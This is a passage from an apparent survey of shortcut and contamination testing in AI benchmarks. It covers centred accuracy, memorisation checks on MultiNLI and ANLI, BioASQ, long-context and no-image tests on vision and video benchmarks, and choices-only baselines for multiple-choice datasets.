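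Shuffling the words produced a similar contrast. The open models kept 32 to 52 percent on MultiNLI, while on the first two rounds of ANLI the OLMo models fell close to or below chance.

### Centred accuracy

Most of these percentages use *centred accuracy*, which, as described earlier, corrects for a model's tendency to favour one answer when input is missing. Muse Glimmer, for example, gave the same label to 96 percent of MultiNLI items without nouns. The researcher subtracts each answer's average score over all items with the same type of damage, then picks the highest-scoring answer for each item.

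Suppose there are two items, and the correct answers are "yes" for A and "no" for B. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on A and 0.6 on B, so it answers "yes" to both and gets one right. The scores are the logarithms of the probabilities:

| | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" | Centred "yes" | Centred "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | −0.11 | −2.30 | 0.20 | −0.69 |
| Item B | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.20 | 0.69 |
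| Average | −0.31 | −1.61 | 0 | 0 |

After centring, the model correctly answers "yes" to A and "no" to B. It had scored "yes" lower on B than on A, but its general bias towards "yes" hid the difference.

Removing nouns lowered GPT-4o's raw accuracy on MultiNLI by 28.2 points but its centred accuracy by only 20.9 points. Centring works best when all the answers are about equally common, as in MultiNLI. If "yes" were right nine times out of ten, centring would also remove the model's justified preference for "yes". Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 did not return the scores needed for centring, so Mistral's 36 percent on MultiNLI, the lowest figure in the range, may partly reflect drift.

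### Checking for memorisation

MultiNLI is old and widely copied, so memorisation was a reasonable first guess. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested it in three ways.

One test for memorisation masks a word in each item and asks the model to restore it. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 56.3 percent of MultiNLI items, but the missing word often appears in the other sentence of the pair, so the model could have copied it rather than recalled it from training. When only words that occurred nowhere else in the item were masked, the rate fell to 29.0 percent, about the same as on ANLI. The test should therefore exclude words that the model can copy from elsewhere in the item.

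They also measured the probability a model assigned to the least likely words of each item. For OLMo 3 32B, these probabilities were highest in the first two rounds of ANLI, not in MultiNLI. A search of OLMo's public training data for 13-word sequences found 72 and 71 percent of the premises in those two rounds, which come from Wikipedia, and 21 percent of MultiNLI's. Of the hypotheses long enough to search for, it found only 1 to 4 percent in either dataset. This suggests that the probabilities were higher for ANLI because the model was trained on many of its source passages, though apparently on few of the items themselves.

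If exposure during training helped, damaging an item should reduce accuracy less when its premise appears in the training data. The researchers tested this in 80 comparisons across models, datasets and types of damage. The 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero in seven of them, compared with about four expected by chance, and the seven differences went in both directions. The search covered the training data of OLMo 2 rather than OLMo 3 and could find only verbatim copies, so it cannot rule out that some models had seen the items. Even so, the results make memorisation an unlikely explanation for the gap between MultiNLI and ANLI.

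The evidence for cues on MultiNLI itself is mixed. The researchers used a hypothesis-only classifier to split the items into easy and hard ones, as Gururangan and colleagues had done. OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on easy items than on hard ones when the nouns were removed, and 18.1 points less when the premise was removed. Keeping only nouns and verbs removes words such as "not" and "never", and in that test the model lost slightly more on easy items. Qwen3.8 and the smaller OLMo followed the same pattern, but the other five models did not consistently follow it. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items than on hard ones when the nouns were removed.

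### New items with and without cues

The strongest evidence comes from 368 new items whose premises are sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026, too late for any of the eight models to have trained on them. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses for most of these items. For 168 items they followed MultiNLI's original instructions and examples, and for 148 they were told to avoid known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The remaining 52 items pair an early version of a Wikipedia sentence with a later one. Volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers kept only those on which the labels agreed with it.

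As planned, the hypothesis-only classifier scored higher on the MultiNLI-style items (65.5 percent) than on the cue-free ones (41.9 percent). The table gives the percentage of above-chance performance that each model kept.

| Model | MultiNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | New MultiNLI-style, no nouns | New cue-free, no nouns | New MultiNLI-style, nouns and verbs only | New cue-free, nouns and verbs only |
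|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 | not run | not run |

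With the nouns removed, all eight models retained more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style items than on the other set. Memorisation cannot explain this, because no model had been trained on either set. When everything except nouns and verbs was removed instead, the advantage reversed in all seven models tested. We would expect this if the advantage came from function words like "not", which only the first test left in place.

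These results call for caution because the difference without nouns is only four points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the sets are fairly small, and most items had a single annotator. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, so they may leave more to work with when only nouns and verbs remain. That would explain part of the reversal, but not why the same hypotheses do worse without nouns.

The models scored between 93 and 98 percent on complete cue-free items, so they could draw the inferences without the cues. However, a high score on MultiNLI does not show whether they drew the inferences or relied on the cues.

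Grok 4.7 is the exception on the older datasets, keeping 43 percent on MultiNLI and 38 percent on ANLI. The other language models kept 1.6 to 4.9 times as much on MultiNLI as on ANLI. Reasoning before answering might help a model recover information from a damaged item, but one model tested on 400 items per dataset and scored by raw accuracy is weak evidence for that. On the new items, Grok 4.7 also kept more where there were cues.

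### BioASQ and the role of knowledge

A model can also perform well without its evidence for a legitimate reason, such as prior knowledge. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran a similar experiment on 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that supplies extracts from research papers as evidence. They damaged or removed the extracts and left the questions intact.

Models tended to answer "yes" when the evidence was poor, so performance was measured by AUC. AUC is the probability that a model scores "yes" higher on a randomly chosen question whose answer is yes than on one whose answer is no, and chance is 0.5. Five models kept 64 to 89 percent of their above-chance AUC when given no evidence. On MultiNLI, they kept 26 to 51 percent when given only the hypothesis.

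BioASQ's questions showed no sign of shortcuts, although the dataset would look like the worse one by the reasoning of 2018. A classifier trained on the questions scored 64.5 percent on recent test sets, just below the majority baseline of 64.9 percent. There was no sign of memorisation either. On factoid questions, which ask for a name or a number, models relied no less on the evidence when it occurred in OLMo's training data or when the question predated their training cut-off. Biomedical knowledge is therefore the most likely explanation, although a simple classifier could have missed subtle cues in how researchers phrase a question.

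A model's prior knowledge limits what BioASQ can measure, though such knowledge is not a flaw in the model. GPT-4o's AUC was only about five points higher with the evidence than without it, so its score is a very weak measure of how well it reads research papers.

### Four conditions instead of two

A small gain in a model's score from adding the source is still hard to interpret. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that models did worst from the claim alone on the HOVER dataset, yet the correct evidence helped them only modestly there, even though they had a lot of room to improve.

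Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, deals with this by testing the same model on the same questions under four conditions:

- no evidence, where the model sees only the question;
- full context, where the evidence is somewhere in a long input;
- retrieved evidence, where a search tool has selected a few extracts;
- isolated evidence, where the model sees only the passages that annotators marked as necessary.

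The share of the available benefit that a model obtains under condition *c* is then

(*S*_c − *S*_no) / (*S*_oracle − *S*_no)

where *S*_c is the score with the full context or the retrieved evidence, *S*_no the score with no evidence and *S*_oracle the score with isolated evidence. The formula resembles the retained share, but it starts from what the model can already answer rather than from chance. Suppose two models both score 0.60 with the full context and 0.90 with isolated evidence. One scores 0.10 without evidence and the other 0.50. The ratio is 0.50/0.80, or about 0.63, for the first model and 0.10/0.40, or 0.25, for the second. Their ordinary scores are identical, but the second model gets much less out of the long input.

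Xia applied the protocol to five fairly small open models. On questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, Qwen2.5-14B had an average F1 of 0.24 with no evidence, 0.73 with the full context, 0.59 with retrieved evidence and 0.77 with isolated evidence. The formula gives about 0.94 for the full context and 0.66 for retrieval, so the search tool was probably leaving out passages that the model needed. (Xia calculates the ratio within groups of similar questions and averages the results, which gives 0.91 and 0.64.)

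On invented data, the same model scored 0 with no evidence, 0.54 with the full context and 0.90 with isolated evidence. Prior knowledge played no part here, and the model's difficulty was finding or using the evidence within a long text. In a further test of input length, the ratio for full context fell from nearly 1 at 4,000 tokens to 0.16 at 32,000.

If isolated evidence does not improve on no evidence, the denominator is zero or negative and the ratio is undefined. This happened in 9 or 10 of 38 groups of HotpotQA questions, depending on the model, all of them groups of comparison questions. In such groups, Qwen2.5-14B had an F1 of 0.70 both with no evidence and with isolated evidence. Dropping these groups removes the questions that models answer best from memory, so a report should state how many groups it dropped and also give the plain scores for all questions. The ratio can also exceed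 1 if the annotators left out a helpful sentence.

The protocol measures how well a model performs without evidence, but not why. Xia's no-evidence score could come from knowledge, contamination or cues, and only the tests described earlier can separate them.

### Long-document benchmarks that report a no-document score

A no-document score is especially useful for benchmarks with long inputs, because these are meant to test whether a model can find and use information in the text. Several recent benchmarks report one or have had one measured by others. The table includes two such scores from *DeepStress* (2026), a study of AI systems that search for evidence, and one each from *SpecRead* (2026) and *CL-bench* (2026).

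| Benchmark | What the model had to do without | Model | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Search | GPT-5 nano and mini | 54–69 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Search | GPT-5 nano and mini | 0–2 |
| MADQA | PDF documents | Six models | 9–15 |
| SpecRead | Hardware specifications | Ministral-3B | 5.0 |
| CL-bench | Texts containing new or obscure information | GPT-5.1 | 0.9 |

The same small GPT-5 models could answer more than half of the questions in HotpotQA and almost none of those in BrowseComp-Plus. A developer who evaluated a search system only on HotpotQA would credit it with many answers that the underlying model could give without searching.

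SpecRead's result is harder to interpret because it averages four question types. Across 60 questions, the model scored 5.0 percent without the specification and 36.7 percent with it. Some questions ask the model to find a contradiction planted in an extract, which is impossible without the extract. A score of zero on these questions is therefore not evidence about contamination, and the paper does not treat it as such. On another type, the model answered 3 of 10 questions without the text.

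Inventing the facts is a more reliable way to exclude prior knowledge. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LongBioBench, a benchmark that generates biographies of fictional people and asks about details such as a person's hobby. Two small models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, failed when they received only the questions. A stronger model would not remember these people either, because they do not exist, but it could still guess when there are few possible answers. For example, guessing scores 50 percent on a LongBioBench task that involves ranking two people by age.

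A document built from invented facts can still contain a shortcut. Yang and colleagues moved the relevant biographies from among other biographies into a collection of unrelated essays, where they stood out. The model they tested performed better with the essays. The difference was 7.9 percent when it had to retrieve a single fact and as much as 88.9 percent in harder settings. Testing a model without the document cannot detect this shortcut, because the shortcut is in the document.

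## Testing image and video benchmarks with the image withheld

The best VQA network of 2015 kept 87 percent of its score without the photograph. Brown and colleagues cite a similar result from Visual7W, another early dataset of questions about photographs, where models given only the questions and answer options were competitive with models that also had the image. These models had all trained on questions from the dataset they were tested on. Today's multimodal models, which are language models that also accept images or video, often have no such training. Even so, their *no-image score*, the question-only score on an image or video benchmark, is as high as their full score on some benchmarks, though it is close to zero on others.

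### Leading models without the images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested four of the best models available at the time: Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Three of the six benchmarks are general: MMMU-Pro (academic questions with diagrams and pictures), Video-MMMU (academic questions about videos) and Video-MME (videos of many kinds). The others are VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level medicine). The researchers used the same prompts with and without the images, and did not tell the models when an image was missing. Without the images, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on average. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 percent, with the medical ones at the upper end.

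On a separate set of 200 questions about images that the researchers never attached, the models confidently described visual details more than 60 percent of the time. When asked to identify the tissue on a non-existent slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a *mirage*. A detailed image description is therefore poor evidence that a model used an image.

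They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On the held-out test set, it outscored all the leading multimodal models tested and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, which makes contamination unlikely. The comparison with radiologists is uneven, because the model had trained on 100,000 similar questions and the radiologists presumably had not. The result shows that a system can get a top score on ReXVQA without being able to read an X-ray.

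### Correcting the ratio for chance

The 70 to 80 percent figure is the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them, so unlike a retained share, it includes lucky guesses. On VQA-RAD, where all the questions in this test were yes/no, a model that scored 80 percent with the images and 50 percent by guessing without them would have a ratio of 62.5 percent but a retained share of zero.

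The correction makes a large difference on MMMU-Pro. GPT-5.1 answered 829 of the 1,730 questions correctly without images, or 47.9 percent, and scored 76.0 percent with them, so the ratio is 63 percent. Asadi and colleagues describe the questions as having four options, so chance is 25 percent and the retained share is

R = 100 × (47.9 − 25) / (76.0 − 25) ≈ 45 percent.

MMMU-Pro also has a ten-option version, for which the same two scores would give 57 percent, so anyone quoting a no-image score should state the number of options. The paper gives enough detail to repeat the calculation for three models on three benchmarks. The table assumes five options for MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA, following the paper's description.

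| Benchmark | Model | No image (%) | With image (%) | Ratio (%) | Retained share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 63 | 45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 73 | 57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 55 | 35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 75 | 64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 49 | 31 |
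| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2 | 68.8 | 47 | 25 |

After the correction, models without the image keep between a quarter and two thirds of their above-chance performance. That is a lot for benchmarks about images, and MMMU-Pro's designers had already removed questions that text-only models could answer.

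The counts also contradict the paper's claim that, in every case, the models scored more points without images than they gained from having them. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.2 percent without images and gained nearly 37 points with them. The counts come from an experiment on filtering benchmarks, which may have used a separate run. On all three benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score with images and the lowest without them. It may have made better use of the images, or it may have been less likely to answer when they were missing.

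Scores with images have risen since then. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* page lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 89 percent. Without a no-image score for the same model, nobody can tell how much of the rise comes from better use of the images rather than better answers without them.

### Silent omission and explicit guessing

The usual way to find questions that don't need an image is to tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this *explicit guessing* with *silent omission*, which keeps the normal prompt but leaves out the image. GPT-5.1 scored lower with explicit guessing on MMMU-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA. Of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, it scored higher with silent omission in 23, lower in 5 and the same in 2.

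They infer that when a model assumes an image is present, it uses patterns in the benchmark that it ignores when told to guess. This is possible, but the evidence comes from one model and one wording. With the guessing prompt, the model also had to write down its reason for the answer, so the two conditions differed in more than the mention of the missing image.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Mirage Probes* that a model without the image may answer directly from patterns in the text, or may form an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answer from that. They looked for evidence inside two open models while an image was present. They labelled a response mirage-like if it was nearly the same as the model's response to the same question without the image, and non-mirage-like if the model had said without the image that it could not answer. They then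 trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to distinguish the two kinds. Given pairs of responses to rewordings of one question, the best classifier was right about 96 to 97 percent of the time on VQA-RAD and 71 to 91 percent on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA. The two routes to an answer are a hypothesis to explain why the benchmarks differ. The labels are also imperfect, because a model that reads an image correctly may well arrive at the answer it would have guessed.

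When the image is silently omitted, a model that notices may refuse to answer. Refusals count as wrong answers, which makes the benchmark look more dependent on images than it is. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026), a study of video benchmarks, reports that slight changes to the prompt are enough to make models answer questions they had refused. Refusals may also explain an odd result in *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), which introduces PoVisLE, a set of questions about images that test knowledge of Polish language and culture. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same with images, but with the image silently removed, Claude Sonnet 5 got only 4.4 percent of the multiple-choice questions right, while GPT-5.4 got 24.0 percent.

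Technical failures can look like refusals. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) asked five models questions with and without images and limited most answers to 128 tokens. GPT-5.5 returned an empty response to 79 percent of the questions without an image and to 38 percent of those with one. It would have been a mistake to treat the empty responses as refusals or as evidence that the questions needed the image.

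Anyone running a no-image test should therefore try both prompts, starting with silent omission, and report wrong answers, refusals and empty responses separately. The higher score is the better estimate of what the model can do without the image, though it is still a lower bound. Repeating only the refused questions with an instruction to guess is also reasonable. But counting a question as answerable if either run gets it right inflates the result, because with four options, two independent random guesses include the right answer 44 percent of the time.

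The rest of the prompt should stay the same in the runs with and without images, because small changes to it can affect accuracy. When Asadi and colleagues added the benchmark's name to the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. All their main prompts named the benchmark.

### The Test-set Stress-Test

Prompting a model without the image shows what it can already answer, but not what it could learn from the benchmark's own patterns. Brown and colleagues designed the cross-validation method described earlier to measure this, and call it the *Test-set Stress-Test*. It works as follows:

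1. Remove the images or videos, and keep the questions, answer options and correct answers.
2. Score a text-only language model on all the questions without any training. This is the *zero-shot* score.
3. Divide the questions at random into five parts and cross-validate, fine-tuning the original model afresh in each round.
4. Record a score *s*(*x*) for each question *x*, taken from the round in which the model had not trained on it. For a multiple-choice question, *s*(*x*) is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. For a numerical question, it depends on how close the answer is.
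5. Average *s*(*x*) over all questions and subtract the zero-shot average, calculated by the same rule.

The difference in step 5 is the model's gain from training, and it can also be computed for a single question. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.70 before training and 0.72 after on one question, and 0.25 before and 0.70 after on another. Both have a high *s*(*x*), so both can be answered without the image. The model could already answer the first question before training, but it learned to answer the second from other questions in the benchmark.

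The table gives results for Qwen2-7B. These scores are mostly probabilities, so they are not directly comparable with the last column, which gives the share of multiple-choice questions GPT-4o answered correctly without training or images.

| Benchmark | Zero-shot | After training on other questions | Gain | GPT-4o without images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0 |
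| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

(Brown and colleagues calculated the gains before rounding.)

The questions in VSI-Bench are about the layout and contents of rooms filmed on video, and its designers generated most of them from templates. A large gain like this one means the answers follow patterns a model can learn from text. The answer to over half of the counting questions is "2", and objects such as dishwashers hardly vary in size, so a model can estimate how big they are without the video. The designers could fix this by varying the answers or choosing less predictable objects.

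Such patterns can make training look more successful than it is. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model, on 10,000 new questions about other scenes, made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with video, from 36.7 to 57.1, and by 18.8 points without video, from 25.9 to 44.7, so most of the gain may not reflect better spatial understanding.

MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, shows the opposite pattern. Training on its other questions did not help Qwen2-7B, although GPT-4o answered 52.3 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly without images. Brown and colleagues conclude that models mostly answer these questions from prior knowledge. They also tested LLaVA-OneVision with language models of three sizes. On MMMU, a larger language model raised the score more than adding the images did, while on VSI-Bench the no-image score hardly changed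 with size. Rebalancing MMMU's answers would therefore help little. However, contamination would produce much the same pattern, since a larger model can also memorise more test questions, and the Test-set Stress-Test cannot distinguish memorisation from knowledge.

The exact gains depend on the test setup. The gain on MMMU is +5.4 points rather than −0.7 if only the model's top choice counts. The higher figure is about the same as the gain on MMStar, whose designers selected questions that need the image. Repeated runs on CV-Bench gave gains of about 13 to 18 points. Keeping all the questions about one room in the same part of the data, instead of dividing them at random, lowered the gain on VSI-Bench only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

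The test takes little computation, about 36 minutes on a single H200 graphics processor for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions. Brown and colleagues also offer a faster version that uses a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) trained on features such as the type of object in the question. The forest trains in seconds and shows which features it relies on, but someone has to design the features for each benchmark.

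### Video benchmarks with no frames and with one

With a video benchmark, researchers can also test a model on a single frame instead of the whole video. *Video-Index* (2026), an audit of video benchmarks, reports accuracy with no video, with a single frame, and with the whole video.

| Benchmark | No video (%) | One frame (%) | 32 frames (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 56.7 | 56.7 | 70.2 |
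| Q-Bench-Video | 48.1 | 63.2 | 72.6 |
| Video-MME-v2 | 29.3 | 28.0 | 36.4 |
| MMSI-Video-Bench | 28.7 | 30.7 | 28.3 |
| Video-MMMU | 56.2 | 59.2 | 70.5 |

Video-MME has four options per question, so the retained share without video is about 70 percent. A single frame adds nothing, and the whole gain comes from seeing more of the video. On Q-Bench-Video, one frame provides over 60 percent of the gain, so many of its questions are effectively about a still image. On MMSI-Video-Bench, the frames barely help, but scores are low in every condition, so the benchmark is not easy to guess, and the model may just be unable to use the video. *Video-Index* told its models to guess, so if GPT-5.1's behaviour is typical, the scores in the first column are probably too low.

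*Watch Before You Answer* reports that models could answer about half of the questions in widely used video benchmarks from the text alone. GPT-OSS-120B, a language model that cannot process video, scored 45.0 percent on Video-MME. Video-LLaVA, an older and much smaller model, scored 39.9 percent with the videos.

The most extreme recent case is *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026), which has 2,023 questions about videos related to dementia care. Without any frames, the top four models scored between 82.3 and 84.8 percent. Adding frames changed their scores by between −1.8 and +0.3 points, even with the number of frames that worked best for each model. Frames did help two weaker models. Keye-VL-8B rose from 62.5 to 75.0 percent, so someone who tested only that model would conclude that the videos mattered a good deal. Its score with frames was still lower than the top four models' scores without them.

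A chance-level score does not rule out patterns in the questions that a model could learn to exploit. In *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about first-person video recordings, Qwen3-8B scored 23.8 percent without the recordings on 1,017 four-option questions, where chance is 25 percent. *SuperMemory-VQA* takes this as evidence that the questions and options reveal very little about the answers. But Qwen2-7B also scored about chance on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions before training revealed their patterns. SuperMemory-VQA would need the same test to rule out such patterns.

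### How much the image adds in different fields

Ahmed and colleagues compared accuracy with and without the image on ten sets of questions. The table gives the average over their five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, GPT-5.5, Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| Question set | Subject | No image (%) | With image (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | Scanned documents | 12 | 89 | 77 |
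| TextVQA | Text in photographs | 9 | 84 | 75 |
| InfoVQA | Infographics | 34 | 88 | 54 |
| Chest radiographs | Chest X-rays | 31 | 67 | 36 |
| PathVQA | Pathology slides | 28 | 46 | 18 |
| ReXVQA | Chest X-rays | 61 | 74 | 13 |
| Video-MMMU | Academic videos | 39 | 49 | 11 |
| MMMU-Pro | Academic subjects | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| MicroVQA | Microscopy | 57 | 60 | 3 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Expert-level medicine | 41 | 43 | 1 |

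The gains in the bottom rows may be too low. A score of 10 percent on MMMU-Pro with images is far below chance, which suggests that the limit on answer length cut off many responses before the model gave its answer. The limit probably also lowered the gains on other difficult benchmarks by leaving the models little room to reason about the images. On MedXpertQA-MM, where the table shows a gain of one point, GPT-5.1 gained nearly 22 points in Asadi and colleagues' tests. The top rows are more reliable because details such as an invoice number or the words on a shop sign are hard to guess, and most of these questions have no answer options.

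At least one of the five models answered correctly without the image on 46 percent of all questions. This figure, too, overstates the problem, because five models have five chances to guess. On the multiple-choice questions the share was 61 percent, while five models choosing at random would reach 70 percent. On open-ended questions other than yes/no ones, where guessing rarely works, it was 17.5 percent.

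What these comparisons try to capture has an exact definition in information theory. For a question *Q*, an image *V* and an answer *A*, the information that the image adds is

I(*A*; *V* | *Q*) = H(*A* | *Q*) − H(*A* | *Q*, *V*),

where H is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the items after the bar are known. "Yes" was the right answer to 98 percent of VQA's "Is there a clock" questions. That leaves an uncertainty of only 0.14 bits, compared with 1 bit for an evenly balanced yes/no question, so the image can add at most 0.14 bits. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the best possible model that ignores images has an average training loss higher than the overall minimum by exactly this quantity. When it is small, training gives a model little reason to use the image. (Their remedy is to train models to decline when the image is missing.) The gain in accuracy is only a rough substitute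 for it, because accuracy also depends on the model and on how easy the answers are to guess.

### Benchmarks where accuracy collapses

Some recent benchmarks do require the image. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents 522 tasks that call for an intuitive judgement about an image or a video, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. The model answers in its own words, and another model checks the answer against a list of required points. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6 percent with the images and videos and 6.6 percent without them. People scored 93.1 percent with them. Without them, the model succeeded on all three attempts in only four tasks. Its score fell more for images (from 55.6 to 2.4 percent) than for videos (from 51.1 to 11.7 percent). Most of its remaining successes were on questions with two possible answers.

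PoVisLE also holds up well. Removing the image lowered the accuracy of the six model versions that Kołos and colleagues tested this way by 32 to 48 points. The best model, Qwen3.5-397B in its reasoning mode, fell from 71.5 to 31.8 percent. The random baseline is 16.8 percent, so the model's retained share is about 27 percent. Accuracy fell to between 48 and 54 percent on yes/no questions, which is about chance, and to between 1 and 12 percent on open-ended questions. On multiple-choice questions, a model had to choose the right answer with the options in several different orders, which makes a lucky guess very unlikely. Qwen still answered 29.1 percent of these correctly without the image. While building the benchmark, the team had rewritten or removed questions that models could answer from the text alone.

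Kołos and colleagues also tried removing the question instead of the image, while keeping the answer options. GPT-5.4's multiple-choice score fell only from 62.5 to 47.7 percent. The image is clearly important on these items, but a model can often pick the option that matches it without seeing the question.

A drop in points can understate how much a hard benchmark depends on its images or videos. In *Moment-Video* (2026), a set of 1,000 questions about brief events in videos, removing the video lowered six models' scores by 9.4 to 20.9 points. These drops are smaller than those on PoVisLE, but scores on Moment-Video are low even with the video. The best model averaged 42.7 percent across the four tasks. Without the video, the models scored between 1.3 and 11.0 percent on open-ended questions.

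AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, is among the easiest benchmarks to answer without images. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the text of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks and sampled eight answers per question. Average accuracy without images was 66.7 percent on AI2D and 51.2 percent on MMMU, the latter close to GPT-4o's 52.3 percent on MMMU's multiple-choice questions.

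### Removing only part of the image

Models may need the image to do well on a benchmark, yet need little of the information in it. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, tested seven open models on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. The models scored between 94 and 98 percent with the image and between 50 and 57 percent without it, which is close to chance. POPE is therefore an excellent benchmark by the usual test of how far scores fall when the image is withheld.

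The researchers then blacked out three quarters of each image instead of removing the whole image. Accuracy was still between 76 and 81 percent. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the retained share was 0 percent with no image and about 67 percent with a quarter of the image visible.

They also blacked out only the object in the question. When the original image contained the object, the models answered "yes" 93 to 99 percent of the time with the object visible and 67 to 94 percent with it covered. Some of the answers about covered objects are reasonable, since a black shape on a baseball player's hand is probably a glove. The answers were harder to defend when the researchers replaced the object with an unrelated one. Six models still reported seeing the original object in 27 to 63 percent of cases, apparently because the rest of the scene suggested it.

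The same study shows why the chance level has to match the question format. Lan and colleagues describe all the no-image scores as near chance. This is true of POPE, but on A-OKVQA, which tests general knowledge about images, the models scored between 38 and 51 percent without the images. A-OKVQA's multiple-choice questions normally have four options, so chance would be 25 percent if the study used that version. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 90 percent with the image and 51 percent without it, so its retained share would then be 40 percent.

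## Testing multiple-choice items with the question withheld

A *choices-only baseline* receives only the answer options of a multiple-choice item. It should score at chance, because the same four options could belong to many questions with different answers. On several well-known benchmarks it scores far higher, so something in the options must point to the right answer.

### How options give the answer away

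One common cue is an odd one out. If the wrong options resemble each other, the one that differs is more likely to be right. One option can also rule out another. If one option is that a plant is poisonous to dogs and another is that it is poisonous to some animals, the first option implies the second, so the first cannot be the only right answer.

Length and wording are cues to the right answer in HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most sensible of four endings for a short text. The right endings come from video captions and how-to articles, while an early GPT model wrote the wrong ones, which are often shorter. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, found that the small model Llama 3.2 1B chose the right ending in 72 percent of items where it was the longest and in 59 percent of the others. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash check all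 10,042 items in the public validation set for flaws. It found language errors in 24.1 percent of the right endings, and in at least one wrong ending in 68.6 percent of items. Much of this difference arises because each item has three wrong endings. If each had errors as often as a right ending does, about 56 percent of items would contain at least one wrong ending with an error. Gemini also judged that 85.1 percent of items had an implausible wrong ending, such as one that recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car.

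A test-taker can also infer the likely question from the options. One item from ARC, a set of school science questions, has the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium. Oil and coal are both fossil fuels, so the question probably doesn't ask for a fossil fuel, because it would then have two right answers. Crossing them out raises the chance of a correct guess from 25 to 50 percent. Trees would answer "Which of these is a renewable resource?" and aluminium would answer "Which of these is a metal?" The first question is more familiar from school, and the other three options are plausible wrong answers to it. Someone who thought it three times as likely as the second would choose trees and expect a 75 percent chance of being right.

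### The first tests on large language models

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested four open models on ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, showing them only the answer options. Each prompt began with 5 to 25 solved examples in the same format. The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 pairings of model and dataset, by up to 33 points. LLaMA-2 70B scored highest on HellaSwag, at 58.5 percent.

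To test for memorisation, the researchers restored the question but made the options useless, for example by putting the correct answer in all four places. Only a model that remembered the letter of the answer could then beat the majority baseline. Just one score exceeded that baseline, and only barely. However, this test would not detect a model that remembered the text of an answer but not its letter.

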